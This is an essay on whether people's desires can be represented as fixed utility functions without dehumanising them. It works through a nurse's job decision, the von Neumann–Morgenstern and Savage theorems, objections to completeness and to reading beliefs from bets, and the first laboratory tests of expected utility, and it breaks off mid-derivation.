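# Can human desires be written down as fixed objectives without dehumanising people?

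## What it means to describe a person by a fixed objective

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Its standard model represents a person by two functions. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers, and a probability function records how likely the person thinks each outcome is. Economists use the model to forecast behaviour and compare policies, and AI researchers use versions of it to build machines that act on people's behalf. Critics object that real people do not choose this way. Some add that treating people as if they did is degrading. This is a separate objection, because how well the model forecasts someone's choices does not determine whether it is degrading to treat them according to it.

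### One decision, written down

A nurse is offered a better-paid post in another city, but her ailing father lives near her present job. A modeller would list her options (take the post or stay) and then whatever affects the result but lies outside her control. Suppose the only such factor is whether her father's health holds or gets seriously worse over the next year, and she puts the chance of the worse case at 40%. The modeller then gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best.

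| | Father's health holds (60%) | Father's health worsens (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the post | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Stay | 70 | 60 | 66 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Staying has an expected utility of (0.6 × 70) + (0.4 × 60) = 66 and taking the post has 60, so staying is narrowly better. If the nurse came to think the risk was only 30%, staying would have 67 and the post 70, so the post would be better even though what she wants had not changed. Much of the model's appeal is that it separates wants from beliefs in this way.

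The numbers come from preferences, which rank one option above, below or level with another, and do not measure happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual method with three holidays. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam is offered either a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes. The odds are adjusted until the person does not mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is 0.75 if the ends are 0 and 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. Similarly, the 70 in the nurse's table means she would be indifferent between staying near a father in steady health and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst.

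Because the ends of the scale are arbitrary, the method cannot measure absolute amounts of utility or compare them between people. Two travellers could agree on every ranking and every lottery even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The method also does not require the nurse to be selfish, since her father's comfort can count for as much in her utilities as her own pay.

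People disagree about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, which is popular among economists, it is what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. If the nurse thinks she would do better to move but stays because she cannot face the paperwork, she prefers staying on the first view and moving on the second.

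### What "fixed" adds

So far the table describes one woman on one afternoon, but a fixed objective is a utility function that stays the same over time, across contexts and however the options are described, and that someone or something sets out to maximise.

In 1977 the economists Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that people no more argue over tastes than over the Rocky Mountains. If they are right, the way the nurse weighs pay against family at thirty will still describe her at fifty, and will roughly describe her colleagues too.

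Context is harder to keep constant. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Pleasure, Happiness and Fulfillment* borrows the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who would gladly eat the last mango in the basket if someone else chose it for him but will not take it himself. The nurse might likewise welcome the new post if her manager assigned it to her, but refuse to apply for it. Rewording a problem should not change anyone's preference either, a principle that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called "invariance" in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Under this principle, the nurse's ranking should be the same whether she hears that moving would gain her £6,000 a year or that staying would cost her £6,000 a year.

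A modeller can make the guest's choices about the mango consistent again by distinguishing outcomes more finely, so that "eating the last mango" and "eating the last mango after grabbing it" become two outcomes. The philosopher John Broome defends this kind of move, arguing that if the setting changes how a person perceives an option, the description of the option should include the setting. But the Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that each added distinction makes the framework less informative. With enough of them, any behaviour would fit. So the claim that a person has a fixed utility function means very little until the modeller specifies which outcomes count as the same.

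### From measured pleasure to machine objectives

The wish to put numbers on what people want dates back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he held that pain and pleasure determine what people will do and show what they ought to do. He proposed to measure a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, chance of leading to more pleasure, chance of not leading to pain, and the number of people it reaches. A legislator would add up the pleasures and subtract the pains for each person affected, then total the results. Bentham did not expect people to do this before every judgement, but he wanted them to keep it in mind. He also conceded that in his own example, the price of land, buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasure, because it depends on what each owner will do with the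 land.

Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises the usual history of utility, in which economists treated it as a measurable quantity from about 1870, then came to treat it only as a ranking of options between Vilfredo Pareto's work around 1900 and John Hicks's *Value and Capital* in 1939. The historian Ivan Moscati disputes the first part of this history. The early economists thought that measuring something meant finding its ratio to a unit, as with length, and many of them already doubted that anyone could do this for utility. Nobody found such a unit for pleasure. Politics also contributed to the move away from measurement. If satisfaction can be compared between people, there is a simple case for moving money from the rich to the poor, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking counts resistance to that conclusion among the motives of utility's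 critics. The economist Paul Samuelson later proposed dropping the psychology and describing only choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, most economists did not go that far, and preferences are now more commonly understood as rankings in the mind.

Ranking outcomes, however, is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers show only order, the 5 could equally be a 10, and the second gamble would then average 5. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to fix the spacing between the numbers. They proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules can be described as maximising expected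 utility. This brought back numerical utility, though the numbers no longer stood for pleasure, and their purpose remained unsettled. Tversky and Kahneman describe the theory as a model of an idealised decision maker that grew out of the analysis of games of chance. When its American defenders met their French critics in Paris in 1952, Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage backed it as a guide to rational choice, while Milton Friedman backed it because he thought it predicted well.

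In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces AI's idea of intelligence from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, through von Neumann and Morgenstern, to what he calls the standard model, in which people define a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell argues against this model. Control theorists who minimise a cost and statisticians who minimise an expected loss follow the same pattern.

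AI researchers still often describe what people want as something to maximise. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on fitting AI systems to human values. They judged that 87% used utility maximisation in some form, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 79% did not define "values". The 87% is less striking given how they found the papers. Their search started from four much-cited papers, most of them about training on human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, software fits a reward function to the comparisons, and training pushes the system towards higher reward, so papers that cite this work will mostly use some form of maximisation. The survey also reports that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, so the figure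 is very unreliable.

### Predicting, explaining and acting on someone's behalf

A hospital that wants to know how many nurses will leave at a given salary can use tables like this one to predict. It need not suppose that any nurse carries such a table in her head, or that she always picks the higher number. A common formula in machine learning, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility like this:

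P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher score. With the nurse's scores of 66 and 60, the probability that she stays is 50% if β is 0, about 65% if it is 0.1, and about 95% if it is 0.5. This description of her can be tested by checking whether its forecasts come true.

The table of utilities does not explain why the nurse stays. Three nurses with identical tables could stay for different reasons, one because she loves her father's company, another because she promised her mother, and the third because she dreads what her brothers would say. The Institute for New Economic Thinking makes this objection using a similar choice, between an ailing parent and an exciting job elsewhere. It says the ranking records which option was preferred but leaves out the considerations that were in conflict. A modeller can respond by splitting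 the utilities into parts, with one value for company and another for the promise. That is an improvement, but it treats the promise as one more quantity to trade against salary, and the nurse may not think of it that way.

Somebody else might also maximise the function for her. Suppose the health service runs a program that estimates each nurse's utilities and assigns posts to make the scores as high as possible. The program uses the table to decide where she works rather than to forecast what she will choose, so an error in it can send her to the wrong city. If she later changes her mind, the program still assigns her a post based on what she used to want.

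People easily shift between these uses, partly because the word "utility" covers both. Bentham deliberately used it both to predict behaviour and to set a target. In AI, *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) objects that "utility function" in the mathematical sense becomes a proxy for the moral sense, and vice versa. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three claims: that people behave roughly like maximisers, that rational agents ought to be maximisers, and that an AI system should maximise what its user prefers. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a hospital could forecast resignations perfectly without learning whether it should let a program assign the posts.

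### The charge of dehumanisation

What exactly would be wrong with treating the nurse this way? "Dehumanising" is a loose word. Here it means denying a person qualities that people take to mark human beings, above all individuality and agency, the capacity to act for reasons one can examine, endorse, reject and revise. Objectification, a near relation, is treating a person as a thing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, found seven ways of doing that:

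- *Instrumentality*: using the person as a tool for one's own purposes.
- *Denial of autonomy*: treating the person as lacking self-determination.
- *Inertness*: treating the person as lacking agency, and perhaps activity too.
- *Fungibility*: treating the person as interchangeable with other people or with things.
- *Violability*: treating the person as something it is permissible to break or break into.
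- *Ownership*: treating the person as something one can own, buy or sell.
- *Denial of subjectivity*: treating the person's experiences and feelings as things one need not take into account.

The features of objectification that Nussbaum lists can occur separately. A ballpoint pen is a tool, owned and replaceable, while a Monet painting is owned but not replaceable, and perhaps not merely a tool. In Marx's account of factory labour, as Nussbaum reads it, workers are treated as interchangeable with one another and even with machines, but not as inert, because the owner is paying for their activity. She leaves open whether one feature is enough for objectification or several are needed, since people use the word both ways. Context also matters a good deal to her. She thinks it is wrong to treat someone merely or primarily as a tool, but sees nothing wrong with using a lover's stomach as a pillow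 if he does not mind and you generally treat him as more than a pillow.

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam identified two sets of human qualities that people deny to one another. People liken someone to an animal when they deny them the qualities thought to separate humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. They liken someone to a machine when they deny them qualities thought of as basic human nature, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity, depth and individual agency. In three studies, volunteers rated personality traits on how far they were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature, and the two ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. Likening people to animals is associated with contempt and disgust, while likening them to machines is associated with indifference.

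A utility model describes the nurse as, if anything, more calculating and self-controlled than she is, so it hardly likens her to an animal. Bentham's version is more open to that comparison, since some psychologists whom Haslam reviews class the pursuit of pleasure among the interests that humans share with other species. The modern version invites comparison with a machine. Haslam notes that critics have called "economic formalism" dehumanising for its deterministic and instrumental view of the person, and he sees clear parallels between Nussbaum's list and the mechanistic form of dehumanisation. However, he is reporting the criticism of economic formalism, and his studies did not test it.

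Nussbaum was writing about sex and pornography, but her list applies fairly well to utility models if we consider each use separately. Prediction could involve inertness, if the forecaster regards the nurse's choice as a mere output, and fungibility, since two nurses with the same numbers are interchangeable in the forecast. Neither seems very serious by itself. A best friend who knows the nurse well can also predict that she will stay. Instrumentality depends on the purpose of the forecast. It arises, for instance, if the hospital wants the forecast only to find the lowest salary she will accept.

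When the model is used to explain a person's choices, the charge is that this denies her agency. Stigler and Becker describe a common view on which an adult's tastes are given, and can perhaps be changed by coercion but not by persuasion. Suppose the nurse's brother convinces her that she has misunderstood what she owes their father. On that view, he cannot have changed what she wants by giving her a good reason, only given her new information about how to get it. The modeller also denies her subjectivity to some extent if he thinks the ranking makes her own account of her choice unnecessary.

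Using a fixed objective as a target is the use most open to the charge of dehumanising people. A program that assigns the nurse her post without asking denies her autonomy, even if its table is accurate. It may deny her subjectivity if its scores come from past choices and leave out how she feels, and it treats her as violable if it counts an intrusion into her life only as a harm that a large enough gain would outweigh. It is less clear whether the program treats her as fungible, because Nussbaum allows that people can be interchangeable in some respect and still autonomous, as voters are when each ballot counts the same. Ownership does not seem to apply to any of the three uses, and neither does instrumentality, so long as the program is working for the nurse's good and not the hospital's. Parents likewise overrule small children constantly for the children's own sake, and nobody calls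 that using them as tools, but the comparison is imperfect because the nurse is an adult.

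## What the mathematical theorems prove about utility and probability

The numbers in the nurse's table rest on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in the 1940s for gambles with known odds, and in 1954 Leonard Savage proved another for people who have to judge the odds themselves. Both are representation theorems. They show that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, a modeller can describe that person as maximising expected utility. Nobody disputes the proofs, but there is much disagreement about whether people's preferences obey the axioms and what the numbers mean if they do.

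### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An early way to put numbers on utility was to assume a formula for it. The best-known attempt came from a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. A ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss needed. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet most people would pay only a modest sum for the ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people care about the logarithm of their total wealth, so that an extra dollar matters less the more they have. This explains why people would pay so little, but it gives everyone the same utility function and doesn't cover options that have nothing to do with money. The philosopher Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's later theorem as a way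 round both problems. They derived a person's utility function from that person's preferences between pairs of options, so the person need not be able to find it by introspection.

Their axioms concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- *Completeness*: the person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is exactly indifferent between them.
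- *Transitivity*: if the person finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then the person finds L at least as good as N.
- *Continuity*: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability *p* at which M is exactly as good as a chance *p* of L with a chance 1 − *p* of N.
- *Independence*: the person prefers L to M exactly when he or she also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.

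The theorem is that a person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then *u*(B) = 0.7.

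Suppose a lottery gives a 30% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 20% chance of C. By independence, replacing B with the equally good gamble between A and C makes the lottery no better and no worse. The total chance of A is then 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, and the rest is C. The expected utility of the original lottery is also 0.65. Any lottery over these three outcomes can be reduced in this way to some chance of A and otherwise C, and its expected utility equals that chance. Since the person prefers A to C, the axioms imply that they prefer a bigger chance of A to a smaller one, so they would rather have B for certain (0.7) than the original lottery (0.65). The same procedure works for any finite number of outcomes.

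The ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they were for the three holidays in section 1. Multiplying every utility by 20 and adding 10 changes A, B and C to 30, 24 and 10 and the lottery to 23, but their order stays the same. The gap between A and B is still three sevenths of the gap between B and C, a ratio that reflects the odds at which the person would gamble.

This freedom is a problem for the program that assigned nurses to posts. Suppose two nurses want the same post, which would raise the first nurse's utility by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4 on scales from 0 to 1. A program that maximises the total gives the post to the first nurse. Doubling every number in the second nurse's function raises her gain to 0.8, so the program gives the post to her instead, although neither nurse's preferences have changed. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two scales, and no theorem about one person's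 preferences can settle that.

The usual argument for the transitivity axiom is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. The independence axiom is plausible because only one branch of a mixture ever happens, so a branch that two mixtures share should not affect the choice between them. In experiments, however, many people make choices that violate independence.

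A person can obey all four axioms without wanting to maximise *u* or ever having thought about it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### Two careers and a $500 raise

Completeness, which seems the mildest of the axioms, requires that a person comparing any two options either prefer one or be indifferent between them. The philosopher Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, challenges it with a case from John Broome. A young man is choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church, and he prefers neither. If his preferences are complete, he must be exactly indifferent. If the army salary then rises by $500, he clearly prefers the army with the raise to the army without it, so if he had been indifferent before, he would now prefer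 the army to the church. But he may well be as undecided as before, in which case he was never indifferent and his preferences are incomplete.

This is the small-improvement argument. A defender of completeness could reply that the young man does rank the two careers and would discover his ranking if he thought for long enough. That is no doubt true of some people, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that it is true of everybody. The reply also makes completeness a claim about a hidden ranking that neither his choices nor his reflection has revealed. Nor does he seem irrational. If the goods of a military life and a religious one have no common measure (the philosopher Ruth Chang would say they may be "on a par"), it seems sensible to have no preference between them.

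Wedgwood's second objection is that the theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many lotteries, while a person can hold only finitely many preferences. This seems less serious. Someone who can add can answer any number of sums without having stored the answers, and perhaps people have preferences in the same way. Wedgwood disagrees because he thinks a disposition to form a preference is not yet a preference and need not meet the same standards of consistency.

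Preferences can still be represented with numbers without completeness. The statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995) that a set of expected utilities can represent preferences with gaps, given suitable versions of the other axioms. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first option a higher number. Two functions are enough to represent the young man's preferences.

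| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 80 | 20 |
| Army with $500 raise | 81 | 21 |
| Church | 20 | 80 |

Both functions rank the army with the raise above the army without it, so he prefers the army with the raise. The functions give different rankings of the army and the church, with or without the raise, so he has no preference between the two.

Choosing is less straightforward than preferring under this scheme. Wedgwood's rule is that an option is acceptable if the person prefers no available alternative to it. He treats this as equivalent to a second rule, that an option is acceptable if at least one function ranks it highest. The rules agree when there are two options. But suppose the young man could also become an army chaplain, which scores 40 on both functions. He does not prefer the army to being a chaplain, because only the first function scores the army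 higher, and he does not prefer the church, because only the second function scores the church higher. The first rule therefore allows him to become a chaplain, but the second forbids it because neither function ranks it highest. People who replace one utility function with many still have to decide whether such compromises are reasonable.

A person like this has no fixed objective, even on a single afternoon. He has definite preferences, and an observer can safely predict that if he joins the army, he will never turn down the raise. But no single function describes him, and an adviser who maximised one anyway would be choosing his career for him.

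### Getting beliefs out of bets

Savage's theorem covers choices where the probabilities are not given, as when the nurse herself estimated a 40% chance that her father would get worse. His own example was a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. Breaking it leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a wasted omelette if it is rotten. Savage treated every act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts obey his axioms, they fit exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a theorem in 1926 to measure degrees of belief, which Buchak describes as a precursor to Savage's.

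The probabilities come from bets. Suppose the cook can bet either that the egg is rotten or that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red, with the same prize for winning either bet. If she prefers to bet on the urn, she presumably thinks the chance of a rotten egg is below 10%. By varying the number of red balls until she has no preference between the bets, an observer can find her probability without asking her what she believes. This assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the egg is rotten, which seems reasonable in this case.

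In January 1971, the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a case where it is not safe (*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published 1987). A man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015) works the case out in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* He makes the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon, so that his wife has a reason to want his honest opinion of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets.

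Mr Smith thinks she is equally likely to live or die. If she lives, *x* dollars will have a utility of *x* to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious with money, so *x* dollars will have a utility of only √*x*. The decision theorist offers him a choice between betting on her death and betting on an event that he thinks has a probability of 0.1 and that can happen only if she lives.

| Prize | Bet on the 0.1 event, if she lives | Bet on her death | He chooses |
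|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 | The 0.1 event |
| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 | Her death |

With a prize of $100 he seems to think the 0.1 event is likelier than her death, and with a prize of $9 he seems to think the reverse. At $25 he would be indifferent. Yet his beliefs are coherent, and he thinks throughout that her death is five times as likely as the other event. He breaks Savage's axiom that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person bets on. Baccelli points out that the measuring technique needs this condition to work, but that failing to meet it doesn't make a person irrational.

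Baccelli's other versions are more worrying because, unlike this one, they give the decision theorist no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose Mr Smith would carry on as before if his wife died, but would enjoy everything half as much, so that *x* dollars would have a utility of *x*/2 instead of *x*. He still thinks her chances are even. His preferences now obey all of Savage's axioms, and he always prefers to bet on her survival, since a prize of *x* dollars is worth 0.5 × *x* to him if he bets that she lives and only 0.5 × *x*/2 if he bets that she dies. Savage's method therefore gives her a two in three chance of living, although he thinks it is one in two.

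No amount of further betting would correct the mistake. All that affects his choices is the product of probability and utility in each state, so anyone can change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to make up for it. If *p* is the original probability of a state and *q* is any new one above zero, the adjustment is:

new utility in that state = (*p* / *q*) × old utility in that state

Multiplying the new utility by *q* gives back *p* times the old utility. The paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses this formula to show that the new probabilities need have almost nothing in common with the old ones. Here are three descriptions of Mr Smith:

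| Chance she lives | Utility of *x* dollars if she lives | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | *x* | *x*/2 | *x*/2 and *x*/4 |
| 2/3 | 3*x*/4 | 3*x*/4 | *x*/2 and *x*/4 |
| 9/10 | 5*x*/9 | 5*x*/2 | *x*/2 and *x*/4 |

The products are the same in every row, so all three men would take the same bets. Mrs Smith, who is deciding whether to have the operation, therefore cannot tell from her husband's bets which of the three he is. Savage's theorem leads to the middle row only because he assumes that money has the same utility in every state, and the bets give no evidence for that assumption over the others.

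Worse cases are possible. If Mr Smith would be so devastated by her death that money meant nothing to him, he would see no point in betting on it, and Savage's method would assign it a probability of zero. If her death would make him an ascetic who saw money as a burden, he would rather bet on something impossible, and would appear to think the impossible event more likely than her death. A more ordinary example is a political expert who is sure that a candidate she loathes will win, but would be too miserable afterwards to care about her winnings.

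The nurse's choices alone are not enough to separate what she wants from what she believes, although that separation was described in Section 1 as a strength of the model. If she turns down the post, she may think her father is likely to get worse, or she may think it unlikely but dread it more than the modeller assumed.

### Savage's reply and a repair that requires asking

Savage replied that the outcomes needed better descriptions. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these can have different utilities. This is a reasonable description of what he cares about, but it does not fit Savage's theorem, which requires preferences among all acts, meaning every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. One such act gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in the state where the operation has failed. Baccelli objects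 that there are infinitely many impossible acts of this sort. He adds that the reply rules out in advance any case in which money is worth more in one state than another, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health.

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler found a fix that still allows such cases. They would also ask Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries in which the odds of his wife's survival are given, for example an 80% chance of "$50 and she lives" with a 20% chance of "$50 and she dies". Because the odds are given, his answers depend only on what he wants, not on his own opinion of her chances. In the version where he would enjoy everything half as much if she died, his answers would show that a dollar would then be worth half as much to him. The decision theorist can then take the products from the real bets, *x*/2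 and *x*/4, and divide them by the utilities, *x* and *x*/2. This gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, which are what he believes.

However, nobody could observe all of these preferences in a choice. Mr Smith surely prefers "$100 and she lives" to "nothing and she dies", but he will never face a choice between them, because he can't decide whether she survives. Baccelli calls these impossible choices, and argues that any full solution for someone with no influence over the event will have to use preferences of this kind. An economist could avoid the problem by giving up on beliefs and recording only the products of probability and utility, which would be good enough for many forecasts. But if Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband thinks, someone will have to ask him and trust his answers.

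### A record of choices or a strength of desire

Suppose the nurse's preferences obey every axiom and a modeller works out her utility function exactly. What has the modeller found out about her?

One answer is that he has found only a compact way of recording her choices. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend this view against neuroeconomics, which uses studies of the brain to build theories of economic choice. They argue that an economist who shows that addicts' choices maximise some utility function has said nothing about addicts' brains. A commentary on Econlib (2006) agrees that two fields with different subjects cannot contradict each other, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How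 mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists do not and could not rely on choices alone. Standard theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal, such as Mr Smith's beliefs, so they also use other evidence.

Buchak calls the bookkeeping view formalism. The alternative is psychological realism, on which utility is something in the mind, such as the strength of a desire. The difference matters most for explanation. A realist can say that the nurse stays because she wants to stay more than she wants to go. If a formalist says she stays because staying has the higher utility, the explanation is circular, since staying got the higher number only because she prefers it. Formalists also see the rows for the three Mr Smiths as three ways of writing down the same preferences, while most realists think they describe men with different opinions about whether their wives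 will live. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a version of realism on which some changes in the numbers are only changes of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the differences between the three husbands are real.

Realism may well be right about many people, but the theorems do not support it, as the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue at length in *Rejecting Representationalism*. Describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Sherlock Holmes as a perfect maximiser who acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences between options. The theorem gives him the same utility function as before, although he no longer maximises anything he wants. Similarly, a man who pours his whisky down the sink may behave exactly like a contented puritan, even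 if he wants nothing more than to drink it.

A realist could answer that no sane person's preferences would differ so much from his or her desires. That is a fair point about Holmes, but it is less convincing about a dieter who gives in to cake. The realist can say that the dieter wanted the cake more at that moment, so he maximised his utility after all. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every passing impulse strong enough to move someone, it is only what remains of a preference after subtracting belief. Utility then no longer measures what the dieter values, and the claim that he maximises it becomes trivial.

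Buchak has a gentler proposal. We understand a person by finding the consistent set of preferences closest to her actual ones, and we treat occasional departures from it as mistakes. If someone usually gets up at seven to go running but sometimes sleeps through her alarm, we say she prefers to exercise in the morning. This is close to how people understand their friends. Whether it works for people in general depends on how far they stray from consistent preferences and whether they stray in a pattern. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it, since other theories at the same level of abstraction predict people's choices better.

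Wedgwood's objection begins with the word "preference", which he says can mean three things in this debate.

If preference means liking one thing more than another, there may be no consistent ranking. A person can enjoy a friend's company because the friend is witty and dislike it because the friend is callous, and having both feelings is not irrational.

If preferring means choosing, the ranking depends on what else is available. When the army and the church are the only options, the young man finds both acceptable. When the army with a raise is added, he rules out the army without it and keeps the church. So he would "prefer" the church to the ordinary army post in the second situation but not in the first, although neither career has changed.

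If preferring one thing to another means judging it better, Wedgwood thinks the axioms can hold only when that judgement is an estimate of how good each option is likely to be. A person who chooses by that estimate is trying to do what is good, and her utility function adds nothing to this explanation of her choice.

The weak point in Wedgwood's argument is that he allows only these three meanings. Many decision theorists have in mind an overall ranking that takes in everything the person cares about, which Wedgwood treats as a judgement of value. Yet a football fan can want her team to win, all things considered, without believing that it would be better if they did. Wedgwood accepts that economists may find the model useful for predicting behaviour, but he disputes that it shows what a rational person is doing when she decides.

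### Maurice and his holidays

As Section 1 mentioned, Broome proposes to rescue consistency by including the setting in the description of an option. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because Rome bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. The violation disappears if staying at home to avoid Rome and staying at home to avoid a mountain count as two different outcomes.

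The explanation is convincing because most of us can imagine feeling as Maurice does. But explanations of this kind, used without limits, can make any behaviour fit. If the description of each outcome includes what the person turned down to get it, the same outcome never appears in two different choices, so nobody can contradict themselves.

Broome responds by limiting the redescriptions. On his rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule allows Maurice's distinction because it is rational to mind being a coward. It doesn't allow one for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, but can't say what differs each time. Buchak compares this rule with two rivals. James Dreier would count outcomes as different if the person in fact prefers one of them, and Philip Pettit would do so if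 they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

Each rule gives the theory some content again, but each has a drawback. To apply Broome's, the modeller has to judge which concerns are rational, so he can no longer claim to take people's desires as he finds them. The other two leave the desires alone, but the modeller has to know what they are before he can list the outcomes. He can't learn everything he needs from people's choices, because Maurice can never choose between staying at home to avoid Rome and staying at home to avoid a mountain. The simplest way to find out is to ask, as with Mr Smith's beliefs.

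### What "as if" does to the charge of dehumanisation

Economists who say that people choose "as if" they were maximising a utility function usually take no view on what goes on in people's heads. This answers much of the objection to using the model to describe people. The nurse might have spent a month examining her reasons for staying, or stayed because her brothers told her to. If her preferences are the same either way, so is her utility function. An economist who writes it down does not deny that she has reasons, just as someone who maps her route to work does not deny that she has a reason to go there. He would be likening her to a machine only if he added that she is nothing more than the function, and no theorem supports that.

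The "as if" reading also weakens the case for telling people to maximise utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that if the advice is only to behave as if one had a utility function, it amounts to advice to obey the axioms the argument started from. The theorem gives no reason why a person who has no preference between the army and the church should have one.

The view that utility only records preferences most weakens the case for using a utility function as a target. To justify the health service's program, we need some reason to think that a nurse is better off in the post with the higher score. If utility measures the strength of her desires, there is at least an argument that the higher score means she gets more of what she wants. If utility is only a record of preferences, the score is higher because she would have picked that post. That is a good reason to let her have the post, but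 also to let her choose it herself, which she can't do if the program assigns it without asking.

The health service could switch to the realist view that its scores measure what nurses really want. It would then need evidence about their minds, and their past choices would not be enough, for the same reasons as in Mr Smith's case. If it tells nurses who object to being reduced to numbers that the scores are only a model, it cannot fairly post them to another city on the grounds that the scores show what they want.

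## Laboratory tests of whether choices follow fixed preferences

If someone's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one utility function fits every choice that person makes between gambles. Economists and psychologists have been testing since the 1950s whether people choose this way, usually by asking two related questions and checking whether any utility function could produce both answers.

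### Two questions about 3,000 and 4,000

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to make these two choices, in which the alternative to winning was always nothing:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | A: 3,000 for certain | B: 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Second question | C: 25% chance of 3,000 | D: 20% chance of 4,000 |

The second question is the same as the first, but with both chances of winning divided by four. Eighty percent of people chose A over B, but 65% chose D over C. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have chosen both A and D.

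Either answer is reasonable by itself, but no utility function fits the two together. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0, which is allowed because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Preferring A to B then means

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and preferring D to C means

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

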